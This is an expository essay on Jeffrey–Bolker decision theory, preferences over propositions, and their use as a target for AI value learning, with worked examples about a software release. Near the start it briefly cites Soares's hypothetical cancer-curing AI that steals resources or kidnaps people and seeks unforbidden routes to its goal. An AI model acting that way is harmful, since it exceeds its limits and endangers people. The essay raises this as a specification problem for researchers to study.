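# Preferences over propositions as a target for AI value learning

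## What a value learner could aim at: scores for worlds or rankings of propositions

Value learning is the attempt to get an AI system to infer what people value from their choices, comparisons or statements. Researchers usually want the system to infer a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in which an agent values propositions, such as "the release ships this week", which can leave almost everything about the world unspecified. Some writers on AI alignment think this theory better describes people's values, and that a value learner should therefore look for preferences over propositions.

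### Learning values from people

The case for having an AI system learn values is that nobody can write them down well enough. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a very capable system with the task of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Forbidding such things one at a time does not help much, because the system will look for the nearest route that nobody has forbidden. Programmers similarly cannot write down a rule for recognizing cats in a video, but a program trained on labeled pictures can recognize them. A value learner would be trained on labeled outcomes instead. Soares asked what an outcome is, and what format a set of labeled outcomes would come in.

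The 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version of the project, in which a system learns an explicit utility function from human behavior and then maximizes it, in the hope of serving people better than they could serve themselves. The essay assumes a utility function and notes only that people often justify using one with a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

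Working methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from recorded behavior, are more modest. As Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers assume that the behavior is the best possible for some unknown reward function, which gives each step a score that the agent adds up over time. They then search for a reward function that would produce the same behavior. Many would, so the researchers need a further criterion for picking one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each moral value its own score, but they then add the scores into a single number, with weights that differ from person to person.

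Developers of language models more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, on which the scores settle how often a judge will prefer answer y to answer z:

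probability of preferring y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(z)]))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73% and a lead of two points to about 88%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as a latent utility model, in which noisy choices reflect an underlying number for each answer. No such numbers can represent circular preferences, such as y over z, z over w and w over y, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) lists the exclusion of these preferences as a limit of RLHF. The reward model also scores answers rather than worlds. An answer leaves open nearly everything that might follow from it, so the reward models in use already differ from the utility function of the theory.

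Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the habit of using a utility function to rational choice theory and its representation theorems. A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, then there are numbers such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in, and that the work still often amounts to maximizing utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Bolker's theorem right next to Savage's as support for the same practice, but the two theorems assign the numbers to different things.

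### The standard frameworks: lotteries and acts

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem generalizes this to any agent whose preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and it never prefers in circles. Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery always matches one in between, and mixing the same third lottery into two options never reverses their order.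 If these conditions hold, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's probability times its u. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally score 1, 4 and 5. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out that one number per outcome is enough to rank all the lotteries, of which there are uncountably many.

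Real choices seldom come with known probabilities, and Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does not assume them. Savage started from states (features of the world outside the agent's control), consequences (whatever the agent cares about) and acts, which are functions from states to consequences. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella is the function that takes rain to "miserable wet stroll" and dry weather to "very comfortable stroll". From preferences among acts that obey his axioms, Savage derived both a probability P for the states and a utility u for the consequences, such that the agent ranks each act f by U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summing over the states s. The agent must rank a very large set of acts, since it includes every function from states to consequences, even one that takes dry weather to "miserable wet stroll". Savage also wanted the agent to describe consequences in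 every respect that matters to her. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that the states must then be just as detailed, because otherwise a consequence could depend on something that the description of the state left out. Savage allowed coarser "small-world" problems, provided they keep the right structure.

Both theories first assign numbers to outcomes or consequences, then give anything less specific an average of those numbers. If outcomes are described in full detail, they become complete descriptions of the world. A function that assigns a number to each complete description is a world-state utility function, which is roughly what an ambitious value learner would have to find.

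### Propositions and their desirability

Jeffrey began by making propositions the objects of both belief and value. A proposition is anything that can be true or false and that the agent can consider, at any level of detail: that it rains, that more than ten millimeters fall before noon, that the agent takes an umbrella. States, consequences and acts all become propositions, and acts differ only in that the agent can make them true. Bradley supports this approach by pointing out that the line between states and consequences depends on who is deciding, since rain is a state of the world for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman with a rain dance. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* stresses that the agent can also have degrees of belief about her own acts, which Savage's framework does not allow.

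The propositions form an algebra: whenever A and B belong to it, so do "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". Bolker also required the algebra to be atomless, meaning that every possible proposition in it splits into more detailed ones. "The release ships this week" splits into "it ships by Wednesday" and "it ships later in the week", each of these splits again, and the splitting never reaches a complete world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an agent who seems to have run out of distinctions can always add a coin toss, dividing the proposition into a version with heads and a version with tails. London and Mohseni (2025) chose the theory for this feature in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They model people who begin with a coarse option, such as dividing an orange, and only later distinguish who gets the seeds and who gets the rind.

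Every proposition has a probability P, the agent's degree of belief in it. Every proposition except the impossible one also has a desirability V, which measures how good it would be, by the agent's own lights, to learn that the proposition is true. If A and B are incompatible, so that they cannot both be true, and at least one of them has some probability, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

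The weights in this formula are conditional probabilities. Suppose the agent learns only that "A or B" is true. The probability of A is then P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)], the probability of B is the remainder, and the formula averages V(A) and V(B) with those weights. Likewise, the desirability of a proposition with many cases is the sum of each case's desirability multiplied by its probability given the proposition.

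Desirability is therefore a conditional expected value, but it need not be the expectation of anything more basic. A and B are also uncertain propositions that can be divided into further cases, and the agent evaluates them by the same rule. Jeffrey uses a single quantity where Savage's theory distinguishes the utility of a consequence from the expected utility of an act. The scale needs a zero, and Jeffrey usually assigned V = 0 to the certain proposition, since learning what one already knows is neither good news nor bad.

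### A release that may have a bug

A software team has a release almost ready. Let R be "the release ships this week" and B be "it contains a serious bug". The team's manager thinks the four combinations are equally likely. She would like the release to ship this week if it has no serious bug, and would rather it didn't if it has one.

| Case | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| R and not-B | 1/4 | 2 |
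| not-R and not-B | 1/4 | 1 |
| not-R and B | 1/4 | −1 |
| R and B | 1/4 | −2 |

Each of the propositions R, B and not-B covers two of these cases, so the formula gives

V(R) = [1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × (−2)] / (1/2) = 0

V(B) = [1/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−2)] / (1/2) = −1.5

V(not-B) = [1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1] / (1/2) = 1.5

The values of the four cases average 0, as the convention for the certain proposition requires. V(not-R) is also 0, so learning that the release ships is neither good nor bad news to the manager, although she cares a good deal about how it turns out.

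A and B must be incompatible so that no case is counted twice. R and B can both be true, so a plain average of their desirabilities, −0.75, counts the case of a shipped bug twice and is the wrong value for "R or B". To get the right value, we can divide "R or B" into B, with probability 1/2 and desirability −1.5, and "R and not-B", with probability 1/4 and desirability 2. Their probability-weighted average is (−0.75 + 0.5) / 0.75, or −1/3.

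V(R) also depends on what the manager believes. Suppose good test results persuade her that the release, if it ships, has only a one in ten chance of having the bug, while she values the four cases as before. V(R) becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6, and V(not-R) stays at 0. (Resetting the certain proposition to 0 would lower every value by the same amount and change no comparison.) She now hopes that the release ships, although her view of what is good has not changed. A learner that recorded only V(R) would be recording a mixture of her values and her forecast.

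Four cases are enough only for the arithmetic. They generate an algebra of 16 propositions, including the certain one and the impossible one, in which the four cases cannot be divided further. Bolker's theorem, which gives conditions under which preferences over propositions yield a P and a V, requires an algebra without such smallest cases. Each row of the table should therefore stand for a proposition that the manager could keep dividing, for example by how many customers encounter the bug or how soon the team fixes it.

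### Which comes first

Anyone who has a utility function u and a probability for each world can calculate a proposition's desirability V by averaging u, weighted by probability, over the worlds in which the proposition is true. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, do something close to this within Savage's theory. They fix an act, so that each state determines a consequence, and prove that a ranking of events that satisfies certain axioms comes from conditional expected utility.

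*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay for alignment researchers, reverses this order by attaching the agent's values directly to events. The value of an event must be consistent with the values of the cases it divides into, but events need not be built from worlds. A reviewer of the essay agreed that the choice of objects for preferences is a real problem but thought the proposal unfinished, because someone would still have to specify the language in which the agent frames its propositions and how their desirabilities change as the agent makes observations.

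This affects what a value learner has to learn. The manager can say how bad a serious bug would be compared with other things that might happen to her team, but she cannot supply a number for every complete world that contains the bug. If her −1.5 is only a summary of such numbers, the learner still has to reconstruct them from some other source. Can it instead aim at V directly, without an underlying utility function?

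## The axioms and Bolker's representation theorem

Suppose a value learner has no numbers from a person and no list of complete worlds, and knows only how she ranks propositions, that is, which of any two pieces of news she would rather hear. Bolker proved that if her ranking meets a few conditions, there are degrees of belief P and desirabilities V that reproduce it through Jeffrey's averaging formula. He published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Both papers appeared after Jeffrey's book, *The Logic of Decision* (1965), but the theorem predates the book, and Jeffrey credited it with making the book possible in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978). Bolker recalls in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that he had originally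 hoped, without ever coming close, to prove theorems about the mathematics of quantum mechanics.

### Which propositions the agent ranks

The agent ranks every proposition in an algebra except the impossible one. The algebra must be not only atomless but also complete, which means that whenever it contains a set of mutually incompatible propositions, even an infinite set, it also contains the proposition that one of them is true. For example, if it contains "the bug affects exactly one customer", "exactly two customers" and so on without end, it also contains "the bug affects at least one customer".

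These two assumptions are in tension, as Mongin and Baccelli (2020) point out in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*. The easiest way to get a complete algebra is to take all sets of worlds, but some of those sets contain a single world and cannot be split. Their example of an algebra that meets both assumptions uses a line segment of length one. Propositions are regions of the segment, and two regions count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of length zero. A single point therefore counts as the empty region, while any region with positive length can be split again. Nobody has opinions about infinitely many propositions, so the theorem describes an idealized agent. Savage's theory has a similar limitation because it needs infinitely many states.

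Fishburn's *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of such theories up to 1980, gives two interpretations that Bolker and Jeffrey offered of what it means to prefer proposition A to proposition B. On the first, the agent would rather hear that A is true than that B is. On the second, she would rather have a random case of A than a random case of B, each drawn according to her own conditional probabilities.

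### Order, continuity and averaging

The software manager has another release coming up, and she thinks one of five things will happen to it.

| What happens | Probability P | Desirability V | Weighted value Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ships on Monday | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| It ships on Wednesday | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| It ships on Thursday | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| It ships after this week | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| The company cancels it | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |

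The weighted value Q is P × V. To find the desirability of any combination of rows, we add up their Qs and divide by the sum of their Ps. None of these numbers appears in the axioms, which are only about how the manager orders propositions. The numbers are useful here for showing how an order behaves when it comes from a P and a V.

The ranking must be complete, meaning that the manager can compare any two propositions, with ties allowed. It must also be transitive, a condition familiar from the other theories. If she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. Completeness is harder to meet, because she must compare "it ships on Monday or the company cancels it" with "it ships on Thursday or after this week", and both with every other proposition in the algebra, including those about the weather in Lima. Bradley lists completeness among the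 assumptions that make the classical theory a poor fit for real people, and doubts that rationality requires an opinion about everything.

The ranking must also be continuous. Suppose each proposition in a sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … includes the one before, and let A be the proposition that at least one of them is true. If A ranks strictly between B and C, then so does every Aₙ from some point on. The same holds for a sequence that narrows down to A. For example, let Aₙ be "the bug affects at least one customer and at most n", so that A is "the bug affects at least one customer". If the manager ranks A below a week's delay but above the loss of her biggest client, she must also rank Aₙ between them for large enough n. The cases that Aₙ leaves out, which become ever less probable as n grows, cannot cause a sudden jump in her ranking.

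Averaging concerns two incompatible propositions A and B. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B tie, "A or B" ties with both. In the table, shipping on Monday has desirability 2 and shipping after this week has −1. "It ships on Monday or after this week" has desirability (0.2 − 0.3) / 0.4 = −0.25, which lies between them. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) justifies the axiom by pointing out that a proposition can come true in various ways and the agent usually doesn't know which, so it can't be better than the way she likes most or worse than the way she likes least.

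Averaging can fail for propositions that overlap. "Thursday or canceled" has desirability −0.25, and "Thursday or after this week" has 0. Their disjunction has desirability (0.3 − 0.3 − 0.4) / 0.7, or about −0.57, which is below both. This happens because Thursday raises the average of each proposition but is counted only once in the disjunction.

Averaging looks a little like the independence axiom of lottery-based theories, on which mixing the same third lottery into two options never reverses their order. But independence is much stronger, as Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains, because it covers mixtures with any probabilities at all. A proposition in Jeffrey's theory brings its own probability along when it joins another. The manager prefers Monday to Thursday, and yet

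V(Monday or canceled) = (0.2 − 0.4) / 0.2 = −1

V(Thursday or canceled) = (0.3 − 0.4) / 0.4 = −0.25

Adding the same third proposition to both options has reversed their order. This is sensible because cancellation has probability 1/2 if she learns that the release ships on Monday or not at all, but only 1/4 if she learns that it ships on Thursday or not at all. A lottery would give cancellation the same probability in both options, say 1/2, and she would then still prefer the Monday option, which would have a value of −1 compared with −1.5 for the Thursday option.

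Someone has to set up such lotteries, at least in imagination. Broome's example is a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although a coin toss cannot determine the weather. An agent in Jeffrey's theory never has to evaluate such a gamble, because she keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

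### Impartiality

So far the axioms have concerned preference, and a learner also needs to know what the manager believes. Wednesday and Thursday are equally desirable to her, so her ranking of the two days does not show which she thinks more likely. Her ranking does show it once each day joins a third proposition:

V(Wednesday or canceled) = (0.2 − 0.4) / 0.3 = −0.67

V(Thursday or canceled) = (0.3 − 0.4) / 0.4 = −0.25

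She would rather hear "Thursday or canceled", because Thursday is more probable and so leaves less room for the cancellation. With Monday, which she likes better than either day, the order is the other way round:

V(Wednesday or Monday) = (0.2 + 0.2) / 0.3 = 1.33

V(Thursday or Monday) = (0.3 + 0.2) / 0.4 = 1.25

The third proposition again gets less weight when paired with Thursday than with Wednesday, but this time it is the more desirable part of the pair. Both comparisons therefore indicate that she considers Thursday more probable than Wednesday. If she had given Wednesday and Thursday each a probability of 0.2, the pairs would have tied, at −0.67 with the cancellation and at 1.33 with Monday. The third proposition must differ in desirability from Wednesday and Thursday, because otherwise averaging makes the pairs tie whatever their probabilities are.

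The impartiality axiom makes this test reliable. Let A, B and C be mutually incompatible, with A and B equally desirable and C either more or less desirable than both. If "A or C" ties with "B or C", then "A or D" must tie with "B or D" for every D incompatible with A and B. If the two days tied when each was joined by "or" to the cancellation, but not when each was joined to Monday, the manager would be treating them as equally probable in one comparison and unequally probable in the other, and no single P could account for both.

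### The theorem and the idea of its proof

Bolker's existence theorem starts from a complete, atomless algebra and a ranking of everything in it except the impossible proposition. If the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies averaging and impartiality, then there are a probability measure P and a signed measure Q such that

A ranks at least as high as B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) ≥ Q(B)/P(B)

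A measure is a function that adds up over incompatible propositions, and a signed measure may take negative values. Desirability is the quotient V = Q/P, which explains the title of Bolker's 1966 paper. Jeffrey's formula follows because P and Q both add up. For incompatible A and B, V(A or B) = [Q(A) + Q(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)], and replacing each Q with P × V gives the weighted average. Conversely, any ranking that comes from such a P and Q, with P above zero for every possible proposition, satisfies all the axioms. Other pairs of P and Q can produce the same ranking.

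How can an order yield two measures? Bolker's device is a function of a level x and a proposition A, which he calls the jeffrey function:

J(x, A) = x × P(A) − Q(A)

For a fixed proposition A, J rises with x and crosses zero exactly once, at x = V(A), so the ranking can be recovered from J. For a fixed level x, J is a signed measure, negative for propositions more desirable than x and positive for those less desirable.

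Bolker's proof goes in the opposite direction and at first uses only averaging and continuity. Averaging suggests that something like J exists. If two incompatible propositions both rank above some level, so does their disjunction, and the same holds below it. This is what would happen if each proposition had a score at that level, negative for propositions above it and positive for those below, and the scores of incompatible propositions added up. Bolker proved that every continuous averaging ranking comes from a function with the two properties of J. But that function need not have the form x × P(A) − Q(A), and if it doesn't, there may be no P and Q that represent the ranking.

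An example shows what averaging lets through. Imagine a manager who hates disappointment. She values a proposition at the level x where the probability-weighted excess of its good cases over x equals twice the probability-weighted shortfall of its bad cases. Four incompatible propositions cover everything that she thinks possible:

| Proposition | Probability | What its cases are worth to her |
|---|---|---|
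| A | 0.4 | 1 throughout |
| B | 0.3 | 0 with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | −2 throughout |
| D | 0.2 | 3 throughout |

A and B are both worth 1. For B, the excess at level 1 is 0.2 × 1, which equals the doubled shortfall, 2 × 0.1 × 1. "A or C" and "B or C" are both worth 0, but "A or D" is worth 1.4 and "B or D" about 1.67, so her ranking violates impartiality. It still satisfies averaging, because doubled shortfall minus excess adds up over incompatible propositions and rises with the level x.

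Impartiality excludes the manager who hates disappointment from the theorem. In Bolker's proof, each level x contributes one signed measure, J(x, ·), and scaling and adding these measures generates a space. He calls the next step the heart of the proof: the ranking is impartial if and only if this space has two dimensions. Every J(x, ·) is then a combination of the same two measures, and a suitable choice of the two gives P and Q. For the manager, no two measures are enough. In slides for a symposium in Jeffrey's honor, *The Logic of Decision* (1998), Bolker compared impartiality to the parallel postulate, without which geometry is still possible but no longer Euclidean. He also called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles", and asked philosophers whether a good decision theory could do with less. Averaging doesn't require anyone to imagine tying the weather to a coin,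 but impartiality restores much of the strength that independence has and averaging lacks.

### Does impartiality need expected utility?

Broome accepts averaging but finds impartiality unsatisfactory. He asks why ties between "A or C" and "B or C" should have anything to do with whether A and B are equally probable. The only explanation he can give is that the value of a combination is the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts, which is expected utility theory. But the theorem was supposed to derive expected utility from the axioms, and impartiality makes sense only to someone who already accepts expected utility. According to Mongin and Baccelli, Bolker and Jeffrey both acknowledged this defect.

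Broome defends the theory by replying that Savage is in the same position. To find out whether an agent thinks two events E and F equally probable, Savage compares two gambles. One gives the better of two prizes if E happens and the worse if F happens, and the other swaps the prizes. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles, she thinks the events equally probable. Savage's fourth postulate is that the result does not depend on the choice of prizes. Broome thinks the only explanation for this, too, is that the value of a gamble is an average weighted by probability.

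This seems to understate how much impartiality assumes. The manager who hates disappointment satisfies the fourth postulate, because whatever the prizes are, she would rather have the better one depend on the more probable event. Savage's theory excludes her through a different axiom, the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, changing those shared outcomes doesn't change how the acts are ranked. Impartiality thus has to exclude some of the preferences that Savage excludes with his most disputed axiom, as well as those he excludes with his fourth postulate. Mongin and Baccelli grant that averaging by itself is modest, since it is a form of the least disputed part of the sure-thing principle. Bradley's claim that Bolker's theorem needs much weaker assumptions about rational preference than Savage's is plausible for averaging alone, but much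 less plausible once impartiality is included.

### Why no proposition has probability zero

Suppose the manager prefers A to an incompatible proposition B and gives B a probability of zero. By the formula, V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + 0] / P(A) = V(A), so "A or B" ties with A. But the averaging axiom requires "A or B" to rank strictly below A. Every proposition in the ranking must therefore have a probability above zero, and only the impossible proposition has probability zero. The axiom also rules out infinite values. If B were infinitely bad, "A or B" would be infinitely bad too, so it would tie with B instead of ranking above it.

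Bolker's defense, as Broome reports it, is that an agent can leave out of the algebra any proposition she gives zero probability. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this as a merit, because the theory never requires an agent to evaluate things she considers impossible. The defense works for one person at one time, but Broome notes that when several people rank the same propositions, they must all give zero probability to exactly the same ones, which is a substantial assumption. Mongin and Baccelli call excluding zero-probability propositions unpalatable, because events of probability zero matter in game theory and for a single agent whose situation changes over time. If the manager is certain that nobody on her team copied code from a competitor, a learner that follows Bolker has no record of how bad copying would be, even if it turns out to have happened.

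The ban also has an odd effect on the agent's own acts, which are propositions like any others. Fishburn considers an agent who can do either A or B and prefers A. Bolker's axioms require her to leave some chance that she does B, even though she could do A. If she were sure of doing A, given that she does one or the other, "A or B" would be worth exactly as much as A. Fishburn does not object to this requirement in itself, but he notes that it sets the theory apart from its rivals.

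Jeffrey's 1978 axioms, as Fishburn describes them, lift the ban by allowing propositions with probability zero and ranking each of them equal to the certain proposition. The certain proposition, which conveys nothing new, has desirability 0 on the usual scale, so the copied code would too. This keeps the mathematics consistent, but this 0 is a convention, unrelated to how the manager would feel about copied code.

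### Finite algebras

Bolker's theorem does not apply to a survey or a data set, because these contain only finitely many propositions. His axioms also constrain preferences much less in a finite algebra. For instance, if no two propositions tie, the impartiality axiom holds trivially.

Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, found conditions for finite algebras that are both necessary and sufficient for a P and a V to exist. The main one, which he called projectivity, is hard to read as a principle of rationality. Fishburn states it using a sum in which each term is a product of four probabilities and two differences in desirability. Roughly, if the terms add up to zero and none of them except the last can be negative, then the last cannot be positive. This is obviously true of numbers, but it is hard to imagine anyone checking their preferences against it. Fishburn thinks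 this field cannot avoid trade-offs between axioms that people can understand and realistic assumptions about the domain.

Mongin and Baccelli mention a second finite version, by Gravel, Marchant and Sen in 2018, with axioms closer to Bolker's. Neither version includes a result on how far the preferences determine P and V. Several theorems, including one for finitely many states, derive the conclusions of Savage's theory from different starting points, whereas Bolker's theory has remained what Mongin and Baccelli call "a mostly isolated performance".

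### Assuming the formula directly

A much shorter way is to skip the ranking and state the properties of P and V as axioms. Bradley's 2006 paper contains such a list as part of a larger system. P is never negative, equals 1 for the certain proposition, and adds up over incompatible propositions. V equals 0 for the certain proposition, and the weighted values, P × V, also add up over incompatible propositions. A proposition and its negation together make up the certain proposition, so their weighted values must sum to 0, and V(not-A) = −V(A) × P(A) / P(not-A). Since the cancellation has desirability −4 and probability 0.1, the news that the company will not cancel the release has desirability 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. The axioms work in a finite algebra, and they allow propositions with probability zero because they never divide by a probability.

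Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, argues that decision theory should start from probabilities and utilities and use them to determine which acts an agent ought to prefer. On the orthodox view, which he attributes to both Savage and Jeffrey, preferences are fundamental, and probabilities and utilities only describe them. It then makes little sense to tell an agent that she ought to prefer whatever has the higher expected utility, because probabilities and utilities that don't match her preferences aren't hers. A representation theorem also doesn't show that the probabilities it constructs are the agent's actual degrees of belief.

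Easwaran starts with a few cases where one act is clearly better, by a very restricted dominance principle, and adds cases where the agent ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer act X to act Y, and ought to be indifferent between Y and Z, then she ought to prefer X to Z. Repeating such steps yields all the preferences of ordinary expected utility theory and some more. He checks at each stage that no new result contradicts an earlier one, so he proves the consistency that Bolker assumes. The resulting order can leave some options unranked. For example, someone may find a life in the army and a life in the priesthood too different to compare. Easwaran's theory allows this, whereas Bolker's axioms require a preference or indifference between the two. However, Easwaran's theory is about acts with uncertain outcomes and takes the utilities of those outcomes as given, so a learner that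 adopted it unchanged would still have to find those utilities.

A value learner that assumes the formula for propositions would choose a P and a V that fit the person's comparisons as well as possible, much as developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers. This procedure returns numbers for anyone, including the manager who hates disappointment. A learner that treats every misfit as noise would keep adjusting her numbers without detecting that no P and V can fit her comparisons. Bolker's axioms show which comparisons to check, and two pairs, one with C and one with D, are enough to reveal the problem. The learner also needs the theory of the ranking to work out which other choices of P and V would fit her comparisons equally well.

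The loss is smaller than it may appear, because the theorem does not guarantee that P is what the person believes, as Easwaran's objection shows. And someone who doubts impartiality has little reason to think that people must have a P and a V. If a learner can also ask people directly how likely and how desirable things are, the shorter way is probably better, and averaging and impartiality can still serve as checks on the answers.

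## Whether values need complete worlds to be values of

Bolker's theorem derives a P and a V from a ranking of propositions without using complete worlds, so a ranking can be coherent without them. Someone could still think that "the release ships this week" is good or bad only because of the worlds in which it is true, and that a learner that stops at V stops too soon. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued against this view in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), though some of his claims hold up better than others.

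### Physical worlds and a function that scores them

Demski rejected a view he called reductive utility, which has three tenets. The first is that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, down to quarks or whatever turns out to be basic. The second is that an agent's preferences come from a utility function that gives each world a number. The third is that this function is computable, meaning that a program can take a description of a world and calculate its utility to any desired accuracy. Demski had met all three tenets together only in conversation, and he admitted that he might be attacking a straw man. He still thought the view tempting, partly because an agent that cannot calculate its utility function seems unable to use it.

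The software manager cares whether her customers lose their data, but a list of particle positions has no entries for customers or data. Such a function would have to find the customers among the particles and identify when a loss occurs. Demski makes this point about beauty and consciousness, for which the function would need built-in detectors. The view also rules out a doubt that people seem to have, since an agent who knew every physical fact could not still wonder how good the world was unless the missing moral fact could somehow be derived from the physical ones.

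Demski starts from the agent instead. An agent can have beliefs about anything she can think about, and she infers both tables and quarks from her experience, so neither has to be treated as more basic. On this picture, a world would be a proposition detailed enough to settle every question. Jeffrey's approach doesn't require such propositions, and Bolker's atomless algebra excludes them. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

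### When the physics changes

Physical worlds are a poor basis for defining values if the agent may later revise its physics. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes what happens when programmers define a utility function over the states in a model of the world that they understand. If a capable agent replaces this model with a better one, the function assigns no numbers to the new states until someone translates it. Sometimes the translation is easy. If utility depends on temperature, and temperature turns out to depend on the movement of atoms, then so does utility. Defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the problem, since the possible inputs stay the same, but programmers want the agent to change the outside world, and the inputs are only a proxy for that.

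Demski would attach the value directly to a proposition such as "the patient recovers". A doctor in 1800 and a doctor today can both rank this proposition, although they disagree about almost everything that goes on inside the patient. Suppose an AI system has learned that recovery is good and later comes to describe patients as arrangements of molecules. To compare two treatments, it still needs the probability that a patient with a given arrangement has recovered, which is the old translation problem expressed in conditional probabilities. The system can at least be unsure of the translation and improve it gradually while it continues to value recovery. An agent with a utility function over the old states could be unsure in the same way, but it would then be treating those states as propositions about the new world, which is essentially Jeffrey's theory.

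The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Demski's essay and agreed completely that the problem is real. She thought Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent constructs propositions and how the agent's observations change the desirability of those propositions. Someone would then have to prove things about the resulting theory that give agents a reason to follow it.

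Her complaint about observations seems only half right, because Jeffrey's theory has a standard rule for them. When the agent learns E, the new desirability of A is V(A and E) − V(E). Subtracting V(E) keeps the desirability of the certain proposition at 0. In the example with four equally likely cases, the manager was indifferent about whether the release shipped. If she learns that it contains a serious bug, V(R) becomes −2 − (−1.5) = −0.5 and V(not-R) becomes −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, so she now hopes it doesn't ship. The rule requires E to be in the algebra already, so it doesn't cover observations that the agent could not have described beforehand. A change of physics brings many of those, so her complaint about language still holds.

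Kosoy also saw no need to give up utility functions, because she had a theory that keeps them. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, an agent's hypotheses cover both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of all possible programs. Different hypotheses can describe the physical state in entirely different terms. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. The agent's loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, depends only on which programs run and what they output, so it stays the same when the agent's physics changes from particles to fields. The agent must sometimes be uncertain without assigning odds, so a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Kosoy explains that with ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that more or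 less every program is always running.

A serious drawback of the theory is that it implies running more programs can never make things worse, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. In her example, a selfish agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. It may prefer either color, but having both experiences must be at least as good as having one, and having neither must be the worst outcome. It follows that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world can never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants. A reader asked how the theory could then model people, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know, and about a year after publication she called this the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy and Appel do show that a utility function can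 still apply after a change of physics, but so far it has to be one that most people would reject as a description of their values.

### The button

A simple case raises a problem for the third tenet, computability. An agent has a button it can press on any day. Pressing is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing is worth −10. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day.

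No program can calculate the utility of every such world to within one point. Given the string that contains only zeros, such a program would have to stop and print a number near −10 after reading finitely many digits, say the first n. Given the world in which the agent waits n days and presses on the next, it would read the same n zeros and print the same number, although the right answer is 10. In general, a computable utility function can never depend much on what happens beyond some finite stretch of the description.

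Preferences of this kind are not bizarre. Someone could want a damaged forest to grow back eventually, not mind when, and think it terrible if it never did. A defender of computability might still be glad to exclude them, since the example comes from the procrastination paradox, in which an agent finds every day that tomorrow will do just as well and so never presses the button.

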